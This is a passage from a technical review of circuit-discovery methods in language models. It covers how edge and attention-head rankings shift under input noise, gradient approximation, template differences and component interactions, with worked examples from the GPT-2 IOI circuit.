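According to the paper, seven edges appeared in over 80%, but its own list has only four above that level:

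| Edge | Share of circuits |
|---|---|
| MLP 10 to the output | 91.5% |
| MLP 9 to MLP 10 | 89.1% |
| Head 9 of layer 9 to the output | 83.9% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 4 | 83.0% |
| Head 3 of layer 8 to the query input of head 9 of layer 9 | 79.7% |
| MLP 5 to MLP 10 | 77.8% |
| MLP 3 to MLP 5 | 72.4% |

The figure of 80% may be an error, since exactly seven edges exceed 70%. The paper also gives the task as IOI in one caption and Greater-Than in another.

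The 330 circuits contain only 464 different edges in total. The published frequencies imply that the average circuit had at least 42 edges, so choosing edges at random would have produced about 11,000 different edges across the 330 circuits. The methods therefore select from roughly the same 1.4% of the model's edges, but vary in which of those edges they include in the circuit.

These frequencies depend on which settings the researchers included. If half of the 330 circuits had used an unusual estimator, the edges it ranks highly would have appeared in about half of all circuits. A frequency of 55% here is therefore not comparable to a bootstrap selection frequency of 55%, which depends only on which prompts were sampled.

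### The noise sweep

In what appears to be a direct test of input noise, Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 and compared the resulting circuits. The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, which means that agreement between pairs of circuits varied most there relative to its mean. Agreement was not necessarily lowest at that amplitude.

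However, the noise here only creates the corrupted prompt. The difference from an input noise test is clearest when the noise ε becomes very small:

- In the sweep, S(e, x, x + ε) approaches zero for every component, because the two prompts become identical.
- In a test with the same noise on both prompts, S(e, x + ε, x_corr + ε) approaches S(e, x, x_corr), the original score.

The sweep therefore has no original ranking to use as a baseline. At low amplitudes, both prompts still have the same answer, and the scores measure how a tiny random disturbance spreads through the model. A new draw of noise disturbs the input in a different direction and can rank different edges highest, even if the model's method for solving the task is stable. At high amplitudes, the noise destroys the names, and patching begins to resemble causal tracing. Méloux and colleagues say that changing the amplitude changes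 the experimental question, so their result doesn't show whether a ranking would survive slight noise with the corruption held fixed.

Other ways of changing the comparison have similar effects. In Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the prompts that show a behaviour and replaced only the prompts they are compared with. On a task about toxic text, the Jaccard index of the edges fell to 0.07 when the comparison text came from ordinary web pages. Yet the vectors built from the circuit to steer the model still worked and pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) used three kinds of corruption to find neurons. It reports that any two kinds shared 31 to 36 of their top 50 neurons, and it calls the signal robust. Those overlaps are equivalent to Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.56, about the level that Méloux and colleagues call unstable.

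### Direct tests are missing

There seems to be no published experiment that adds weak noise to both prompts, keeps the intervention fixed, and ranks the components again, though several come close.

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) added white noise to images and reported that their causal explanations were more stable than the alternatives. They studied LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and ResNet18, a larger image classifier, and later four networks trained on photographs. They weakened or removed the outgoing connections of each filter or neuron and measured the change in the network's score for a class such as "3". They then built a causal graph for each class from the filters and neurons that had a statistically significant effect.

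For the noise test, they built this graph once, from images without added noise. They then used it to map the important pixels in each image and in its noisy copies, and measured how much the maps differed. The maps changed less than those from the seven other methods they tried on LeNet and ResNet18. But because the graph was fixed, noise could not add or remove nodes, so the test does not show whether the same nodes would have been important on noisy images.

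Ahmad and colleagues also found that, over 1,000 runs, 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in the graph every time. This doesn't show whether rankings survive small changes to the input, because the researchers varied how strongly they weakened the connections and kept the images the same. The graph also records only whether an effect is significant, so the order of the nodes could have changed completely. In a separate experiment, they rank neurons by the size of their effects, but without adding noise.

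Image noise changes the labels that automatic methods give to neurons. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images used to describe neurons in VGG16, an image classifier. In one late layer, the noise changed the concept that one labelling method assigned to over 17% of neurons and the description that another method gave to over 40%. These labels depend on which images activate a neuron, so a neuron can get a new label while its effect on the output stays the same.

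For text, the nearest equivalent is replacing one word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The features come from networks trained to imitate part of a language model in a form that people can label. The Jaccard index between the two sets, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on the model and the type of imitating network. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 when they replaced every content word before the target.

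Ladner and Althoff treat these replacements as attacks, so ordinary synonyms may have less effect. They also rank features by activation, and a very active feature can have little effect on the output. The two extremes, 0.37 and 0.79, both come from GPT-2, with different types of imitating network. That suggests much of the instability comes from the imitation or from the part of the model it covers. Replacing one word with a synonym also changed the model's predicted next word in 21% of cases, so its behaviour wasn't constant either.

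The same problem affects *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which appended one unrelated word, such as "banana", to a question. It found that some internal features became more active and influential, while the features it associates with reasoning became less so. But a random word also reduced the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models whose features it traced, from 24% to 16%, so that model fails the behaviour check.

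A direct test would also need a control without input noise, because some hardware gives slightly different results each time it runs the same prompt. In *Characterize Then Distill*, the outputs of six identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.046 nats (a unit of log-probability), so the paper does not report single-head effects near that size. At the weakest noise levels in a sweep, a researcher without this control could mistake hardware rounding errors for sensitivity to the input.

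## Separating approximation error from differences between prompts

A changed ranking doesn't prove that the model is sensitive to its input, even after a control run has ruled out rounding errors. Rankings of edges usually come from gradient approximations, which can vary much more than the scores they estimate. A researcher can test for this by recomputing the scores of leading and borderline components with exact patching. The rankings are also usually based on averages over several templates, and the model may use different components for different templates. A researcher can test for this by ranking the components separately for each template.

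### How gradients stand in for patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats the output as a linear function of each edge's activation. If a_e(x) is the activation that edge e carries on prompt x, the estimated score is the change in activation times the gradient:

S(e) ≈ (a_e(x) − a_e(x_corr)) · ∂Y/∂a_e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. For 100 pairs in GPT-2 small, that is 300 passes, while exact patching of every edge needs more than three million.

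The gradient can come from either prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take it from the clean prompt, which estimates the effect of corrupting one component in a clean run. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes a version that takes it from the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring one component in a corrupted run. These two effects can differ, so two implementations of EAP can give different results even when each approximates its own effect well.

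Kramár and colleagues found two ways the linear estimate misses important components. One is saturation. A head computes a raw value for each token and converts these values into shares of attention between 0 and 1. Suppose the raw value for one token is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and the values for the other tokens don't change. If the share follows the standard S-shaped curve, it falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.02.

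Saturation can also make a stable score look unstable. If input noise lowers both raw values by 1, to 5 and −3, the true drop grows by 8%, from 0.88 to 0.95, but the estimate grows by 170%, from 0.020 to 0.053, because the slope at 5 is much steeper than at 6. A ranking based on EAP could therefore change considerably under noise that hardly affects the exact scores.

The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

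AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed, addresses both problems. For saturation, it recomputes the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so if two paths cancel, blocking one can reveal the effect of the other. This requires one backward pass per layer.

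As evidence of cancellation, the AtP\* paper reports that three badly underestimated components had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The third has no direct effect, so its low estimate must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths. AtP\* averages absolute values across prompts, so a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half ranks high, although its mean signed effect is zero.

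### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP-IG averages the gradient over K equal steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt. If x⁰ is the corrupted prompt, xᴷ the clean one and aᵏ the edge's activation at step k, then

EAP-IG score = (aᴷ − a⁰) · (1/K) Σ ∂Y(xᵏ)/∂a, summed over k = 0, …, K − 1

Every gradient gets the same weight, even though the activation may barely move in some steps and jump in others. "Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs" proposes conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which weights each gradient by the movement in its own step:

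CEAP score = Σ (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ) · ∂Y(xᵏ)/∂a, summed over the same k

The paper illustrates the difference with an output that is the sum of two branches, A and B. Multiplied by three to give whole numbers, its example looks like this:

| Step | Movement of A | Gradient for A | Movement of B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A moves furthest in the second step, when its movement has no effect on the output. It changes the output by 2 in total, and B changes it by 3. The methods score the branches as follows:

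| Method | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2 | 3 | B |
| EAP | 5 | 3 | A |
| EAP-IG | 3.33 | 3 | A |
| CEAP | 2 | 3 | B |

EAP multiplies A's total movement of 5 by the gradient at one end, which is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the same movement by the average gradient, which is 2/3. Both methods give A credit for the movement in the second step.

EAP-IG lacks a property the paper calls additive order preservation. When the output is a sum of separate branches, this property requires that if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first branch gets the larger absolute score. Conductance has this property because, for such a sum, adding up gradient times movement along the path gives exactly the change in the branch's own contribution. This equality is only approximate with finitely many steps, and the experiments used 200.

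The proof doesn't cover components that interact. One example is Y = ab + c, where a and b go from 0 to 1 and c goes from 0 to 0.75. Conductance ranks c first, with a score of 0.75 against 0.5 each for a and b, although patching a or b alone lowers the output by 1 and patching c lowers it by only 0.75.

To test whether CEAP gives steadier circuits, the paper drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits in all six pairs. It did this separately for each template of IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B (the Pythia models are open and share the same training data). CEAP's average Jaccard index was higher than or about the same as EAP-IG's. The paper plots the indices against circuit size but doesn't list them or give a single figure for the improvement.

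Both methods used the same prompts and model, so some of the variation between samples seems to come from the estimator. But agreement between subsets doesn't show that the scores are right, because an estimator can be wrong in the same way on every subset. CEAP's circuits were also not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, and the paper didn't check their edges against exact patching.

### Recomputing the scores near the top

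Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient estimate only to decide which components to patch first. The researcher then patches components in descending order of the estimate's absolute value, replacing each estimate with an exact score. For a circuit of 20 edges, patching the top 200 edges on 100 pairs of prompts takes 20,200 runs, or 40,400 with a noisy version of each pair.

If adding noise changes the estimated ranking of these 200 edges but not the exact ranking, approximation error is the likely cause. If the exact ranking also changes, the researcher can look for a cause in the prompts or the model. Exact scores also vary less from prompt to prompt, so they often need fewer prompts for the same precision.

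Recomputing only the top scores can't recover an important component that the estimate ranked too low to make the shortlist. The IOI head that fell from 7th to 27th place under a gradient approximation would be left out of a shortlist of 20 heads but included in one of 30.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a way to bound the size of such misses. Their method sets aside the components that the estimate ranks highest and patches random subsets of the rest. Subsets containing a strong component would tend to have a large effect, so consistently small effects make a large miss unlikely. A strong component can still go undetected if others in its subset cancel its effect, so the check needs many different subsets.

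*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of method can matter a great deal. It compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which patches each edge in turn and removes it if the output changes by less than a threshold. On a copying task, with circuits of equal size, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer on 92% of prompts in Pythia-160M and EAP-IG's on 15%. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 88% and 2%, and the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.28.

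This gap may have causes other than gradient error. ACDC measures each edge after removing others, while EAP-IG scores every edge in the intact model. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point out that taking the top edges of a ranking can leave some of them disconnected. Testing EAP-IG's top edges with exact patching would show how much of the gap comes from gradient error.

### Ranking each template separately

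An average over templates can produce a ranking that is wrong for every one of them. Suppose half the prompts come from each of two templates:

| Head | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C ranks first on average but second in both templates. A and B tie on average, so even slight noise can determine which ranks higher, although their scores differ by 1.0 in each template. The averages also depend on the mix of prompts. If 70% of the prompts came from template 1, A would rank first with an average of 0.7. A researcher who sees only the averages could attribute both changes in ranking to noise or sampling.

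*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested whether real templates differ like this. It used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random estimation error can't easily explain this pattern, because it would reduce the overlap within groups too.

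The split is less sharp in other tasks and models. For Greater-Than, the paper groups the prompts by the tens digit of the start year, and the circuits change gradually from one digit to the next. The paper also tests twelve small models trained on code, ten of which have most of their weights set to zero to make their circuits easier to interpret. The average Jaccard index between templates ranges from 0.21 to 0.45, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of the same size. These templates clearly share edges, so an average over them would be less misleading than in GPT-2 small.

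The two groups in GPT-2 small may partly reflect which word the corrupted prompt changes. In "The teachers the parent", the corrupted prompt changes the last noun, so the information is at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it changes words near the start, so attention heads have to move the information to the end. The two prompts would need different edges even if the model used the same rule to choose the verb.

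The paper tried these two prompts with each other's circuits. The circuits have 754 and 712 edges and share 164, about ten times as many as two random sets would. The table gives the usual difference in verb probabilities:

| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

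The borrowed circuit preserves most of the preference for the right verb form on the first prompt, but it prefers the wrong form on the second. The paper presents this as one case in which a circuit works against its intended purpose, so the result doesn't show how often circuits fail on other templates.

The paper seems to go too far in concluding that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because anyone can invent new templates. New templates could keep using the same few circuits, and the paper finds groups of templates whose circuits share most of their edges. Its evidence supports ranking components separately for each group, provided exact patching confirms the split. Exact patching matters here because a gradient estimate can be wrong in the same way for every prompt in a template, for example if an attention head is saturated in one template but not in another.

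### Different rankings for different subtasks

A template can also cover problems that the model handles differently. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on addition problems of the form "a + b =". He divided them into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked the model's 79,000-plus edges separately for each subtask.

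He linked two subtasks if Spearman's ρ between their rankings was at least 0.6. This produced about five clusters:

- Both numbers have the same length.
- Their lengths differ by one digit.
- The first number is longer.
- The second number is longer.
- The second number has a single digit.

At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one cluster. Sun sees this as a sign that addition relies on a common set of components. However, subtasks can be in the same cluster because a chain of links connects them, so the correlation between two of them may be well below 0.4. Since ρ also depends heavily on the many edges that hardly matter, his comparison of the top 200 edges is more informative. The circuits for adding two eight-digit numbers and for adding two seven-digit numbers share many edges, while the circuit for adding a two-digit number to a seven-digit number is clearly different.

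The prompts that differ in ranking also differ in accuracy. Gemma answered 70% of problems correctly when the first number had six digits and the second had two, but only 47% when the order was reversed. A model that used the fact that a + b equals b + a should do equally well on both, so Sun takes the separate clusters as evidence that Gemma doesn't use it.

Low accuracy makes some of these rankings hard to interpret. Gemma got only 3% of problems right when adding a six-digit number to an eight-digit one. Such subtasks fail the behaviour check, and their rankings reflect the model's errors as much as its method of addition.

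Sun's second study shows that a changed ranking can be a good sign. He tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet the model's edge rankings differed significantly between the two versions, and adding parentheses reduced its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The rankings differed there too, but performance changed much less. Sun could not have told from the rankings alone which difference was a problem.

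Sun acknowledges that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure. He considers this redundancy undesirable, since a model with one mechanism for the whole task should generalize better. But it means that two different rankings may still describe the same mechanism.

### Different edges, same computation

In "Many Circuits, One Mechanism", Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaced the repeated five words with other words. The experiment used four bands of word frequency and a control condition that sampled words by their frequency in Pythia's training text. Running ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75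 circuits.

| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Jaccard index between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from two samples of the same band, and the circuits worked nearly as well on other bands as on their own. The low overlap between bands in the larger models is therefore not enough to show that these models use different circuits for rare and common words.

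In models with more than 70M parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition mostly ranked near or below the cutoff when EAP-IG scored them independently. Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same information, and that small differences between samples determine which routes ACDC keeps.

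They also report that adding edges specific to one band improves accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. However, in every model, the improvement on the edges' own band equals the entire accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and the full circuit. This suggests that the added set contained every edge outside the common core, not only those unique to one band. If so, the result still shows that whole circuits transfer, but it doesn't show that the unique edges have no special role.

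The averages also hide a sizeable difference in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The paper attributes this to circuit size, since ACDC kept more edges for rare words. In a second experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models. Circuits again worked well across bands.

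Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the circuits. They replaced a model's hidden state at the last position with the state from another prompt, and models with more than 70M parameters gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The results were almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These figures come from later layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so they show that the bands share a format for the answer but give less evidence about the steps that produced it.

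To check that the method can detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or use a memorized table. In six of the models, removing attention heads impaired only copying and removing MLPs impaired only use of the table, which confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The Jaccard index between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it may miss subtler cases in larger models.

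None of this refutes the finding about templates, because the frequency experiment never changed the template. Its closest comparison was with a version of the copying task that left out the ten unrelated words. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the long and short prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.54. The short-prompt circuit answered 80% of long prompts correctly, and the long-prompt circuit answered 89% of short ones. But removing filler words is a much milder change than moving the noun that determines the verb.

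### Telling the explanations apart

The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Cause of the unstable ranking | Exact rankings from two halves of one template | Exact rankings from two templates | Circuit from one template used on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Agree | Agree | Works |
| Separate mechanisms | Agree | Differ | Fails |
| One mechanism with interchangeable routes | May differ | Differ about as much as the halves | Works |

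The word-frequency results fit the last row. GPT-2 small's two groups of agreement templates look more like separate mechanisms, because circuits overlap within each group but hardly at all between groups, and one circuit failed completely when used on a template other than its own. This interpretation is tentative because the rankings came from gradients and only one pair of prompts was tested.

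The decisive test is to use each template's circuit on every other template:

1. Split each template's prompts into two halves. On the first half, use the gradient estimate to make a shortlist, patch the shortlisted components exactly, and choose circuits of the same size for all templates.
2. Run each circuit on the second half of every template, including its own. Replace everything outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt.
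3. Compare the results with those of the template's own circuit and of random circuits of the same size.

The circuits being compared should be the same size, because a larger circuit may transfer better just by including more of the model. The test also has to keep only the selected edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, which can make an incomplete circuit appear to work on any template. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised the accuracy of their common core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

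If a template's own circuit scores 90%, one borrowed from another template scores 60%, and a random one scores 0%, the two templates probably share part of the mechanism. Exact patching of the edges that appear in only one template's circuit can then show which of them the other template needs.

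## When a component's effect depends on other components

A component's exact score can change even though the component does the same thing as before. Patching measures how much the output suffers when one component is wrong, and that depends on how well the others can make up for it. Take a toy model with three components, whose activations combine like this:

Y = min(1, m1 + m2) + m3

The activations m1 and m2 are partial substitutes, because their sum has no further effect once it reaches 1. Suppose all three activations are zero on the corrupted prompt, and m1 = 1.0, m2 = 0.9 and m3 = 0.15 on the clean one. The clean output is then 1.15. If the researcher patches m1, m2 still supplies 0.9, so the output falls by only 0.10. Patching m3 instead lowers it by 0.15, so m3 ranks above m1.

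Now suppose that input noise lowers m2 from 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves the other two alone. The table shows the ordinary scores, and the scores from patching in the other direction, where the researcher restores a clean value in the corrupted run:

| Component | Patched in clean run | Same, with noise | Restored in corrupted run | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
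| m2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| m3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the clean run, m1 overtakes m3 although neither activation has changed. The activation of m2 did change, but m2 still scores zero and ranks last. The clean output is 1.15 with or without noise, so the behaviour check wouldn't detect this either. For these values, the score of m1 is 1 − m2, so m1 moves ahead of m3 when m2 drops below 0.85.

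Restoring clean values gives the order m1, m2, m3 both times, but it isn't safer in general. The example keeps the corrupted values at zero. If the noise also raised m2 from 0 to 0.1 on the corrupted prompt, restoring m1 would add 0.9 instead of 1.0. Restoring also fails completely for components that only work together, which are common in real circuits.

### Four runs and one interaction

The gap between the two directions has an exact formula. Call the effect of restoring a component in the corrupted run its restoration score. In "The Curse of Multiple Mediators", Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

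component score = restoration score + interaction

where the interaction of component e is

I = Y(x) − Y(x_corr with e from x) − Y(x with e from x_corr) + Y(x_corr)

The formula needs four runs, one for each combination of a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted prompt. For m1 without noise, they give these outputs:

| | m1 clean | m1 corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
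| Corrupted prompt | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The component score is the difference in the first row, and the restoration score is the difference in the second. The interaction is the component score minus the restoration score, which is 0.10 − 1.00 = −0.90 without noise and 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80 with it. The restoration score stays at 1.00, so the whole change in the score of m1 is a change in its interaction.

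Interactions between components are hard to avoid in a transformer because every head and MLP adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. When a researcher patches one head, later layers still receive unpatched information from earlier layers and from the other heads in the same layer, and they combine it non-linearly with the patched output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let δ_e be the difference between the component's output on the clean and on the corrupted prompt, and δ_B the same difference for everything that bypasses it. If the rest of the model is smooth, then

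I = δ_eᵀ H̄ δ_B and |I| ≤ ‖δ_e‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max‖H‖

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, H̄ is its average over the region between the four runs, and max‖H‖ is the largest curvature in that region. The toy model has a kink at 1, so only the four-run formula applies to it. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects on the output add up.

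The paper doesn't test small input noise. It compares the two patching directions and several kinds of corrupted prompt, so any conclusion about noise drawn from it is an inference. The formula suggests why weak noise could matter. δ_e and δ_B measure the distance between the clean and corrupted prompts, which stays large even when the noise is small, so the interaction need not vanish with the noise. Noise can change the interaction by changing the component, its bypass or the curvature. In the toy model, it changes only the bypass. The bound limits how large an interaction can be, but doesn't directly limit how fast it changes.

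When the interaction is zero both with and without noise, any change in the component's score must also appear in its restoration score. Zero interaction can look normal because it is common in some test models. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, because the correct circuits are known. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. A ranking method could therefore pass a noise test on these models and still do poorly on a trained one.

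### How much the two rankings disagree

To see how much interactions matter in trained models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every attention head in both directions with exact patching and calculated Spearman's ρ between the two rankings. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task and corrupted prompt | ρ |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
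| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, start year changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks, ρ was even lower in larger models. It was 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

The paper's explanation is that the rankings agree when the two prompts are similar, as the formula would predict. The two IOI rows are the best evidence for this because they share a task and model and differ only in the corrupted prompt. The other rows also differ in task, so they can't isolate the effect of similarity.

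The top of the ranking changes too. With unrelated names in GPT-2 small, the two rankings share only four of their top ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.25) and none of their top three. A low ρ over all heads would not show this by itself, because it can come from the many heads that hardly matter.

Having the highest agreement is not enough reason to choose a corruption. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so patching can't find heads that only detect the repetition. All four induction heads in the circuit, which help detect it, drop out of the top 26 under this corruption, but one of them ranks second when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names.

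### A leading head that ranks twelfth

The IOI circuit shows what these disagreements look like for individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks are signed ranks among all 144 heads:

| Head and role | Restoration score (rank) | Interaction | Component score (rank) |
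|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6, Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10, backup head | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6, directs attention away from the wrong name | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5, induction head | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L10H7, opposes the right name | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

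Head L9H9 copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. But patching it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. The interaction of −2.281 moves the head from first to twelfth in the ranking.

L9H6 does the same job and falls from second place to 142nd. A researcher who looked only at its component score would conclude that it works against the right answer. It would rank ninth by absolute score, so the researcher might include it in the circuit with the wrong description.

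Because L9H9's score is the small difference between two large numbers, a modest change in either could change the score a lot. If noise weakened its interaction by 10% and changed nothing else, its score would rise from 0.294 to 0.522, moving it from 12th place to 6th. If noise also weakened the restoration score by 10%, the component score would instead fall to 0.265, and L9H9 would drop one place at most. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the effect of real noise.

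Differences between prompts provide some evidence. The published confidence intervals imply that L9H9's component score has a standard deviation of about 0.60 across prompts, twice its mean, while its restoration score has a standard deviation of about 1.18, less than half its mean. How reliable this head looks therefore depends heavily on the direction of patching. But many heads show the opposite pattern. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the restoration score's standard deviation across prompts is larger than the size of its mean.

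### Heads that only work together

L5H5 and L8H6 show the opposite pattern to L9H9. They are the two highest-ranked heads in the clean run, but restoring either one alone has almost no effect. Both belong to a chain that detects the repeated name and keeps the Name Movers from attending to it. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so a single restored head has no useful information to receive or pass on.

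The same is true of the other heads early in the chain. The circuit has nine heads that detect duplicates, continue repeated sequences or look at the previous token. All nine are among the top 26 by component score, but only L5H5 (19th) is among the top 26 by restoration score. A researcher who dropped the clean-run score to remove interactions would miss a whole stage of the circuit.

Noise could also weaken a later head in the chain. Patching L5H5 would then have a smaller effect, even if L5H5 still detected the repetition perfectly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed this dependence with full patching, which is a far larger change than weak noise. They paired each of the four heads that direct attention away from the wrong name with each of the nine early heads. In all 36 pairs, patching one head reduced the effect of patching the other. Patching L5H5 and L8H6 together had an effect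 0.503 smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

The two heads that oppose the right name rank at the bottom in both directions, so their rank doesn't depend on which direction a researcher uses. Their scores still depend on other heads. Patching L8H6 cuts the harm from each by about half.

### What backup heads do

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in the IOI circuit by removing the Name Movers and checking which other heads' effects increased. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same pattern in factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation there at about 70%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in models of many sizes and from several families. It was usually incomplete and occurred mostly for heads in later layers.

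In GPT-2 small, other heads compensate almost fully when the three Name Movers are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight documented backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

The name "backup head" suggests a spare part that starts working when the original breaks. Only some of the eight fit this description. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues chose the eight with a 2% threshold that they themselves called arbitrary, and that only four of them behave like Name Movers. Three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are patched. The biggest changes occur in other heads:

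| Head | Score with Name Movers intact | Score with Name Movers patched |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7, opposes the right name | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| L11H2, backup head | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H2, backup head | +0.05 | +0.31 |

L10H7's score rises by 1.52, while the scores of the eight backup heads rise by a total of 1.06. So much of the compensation seems to come from L10H7 no longer doing harm, rather than from the backup heads taking over.

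A backup head might stay inactive until the damage is serious, or it might respond in proportion to the damage. The difference matters for a noise test because a head that responds in proportion would also react to small changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested which description is more accurate. They moved L9H6 and L9H9 part of the way from their values on one IOI prompt to their values on a copy with the names swapped. At each step, they measured how much ten heads in the last two layers contributed to the right answer.

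As the signal from the Name Movers weakened, seven of the ten heads opposed the right name less or supported it more, roughly in proportion to the change. L10H7 responded most, seven times as strongly as L11H2, which came second. This experiment used different prompts and a different measure from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, so it is reassuring that the same two heads came first in both.

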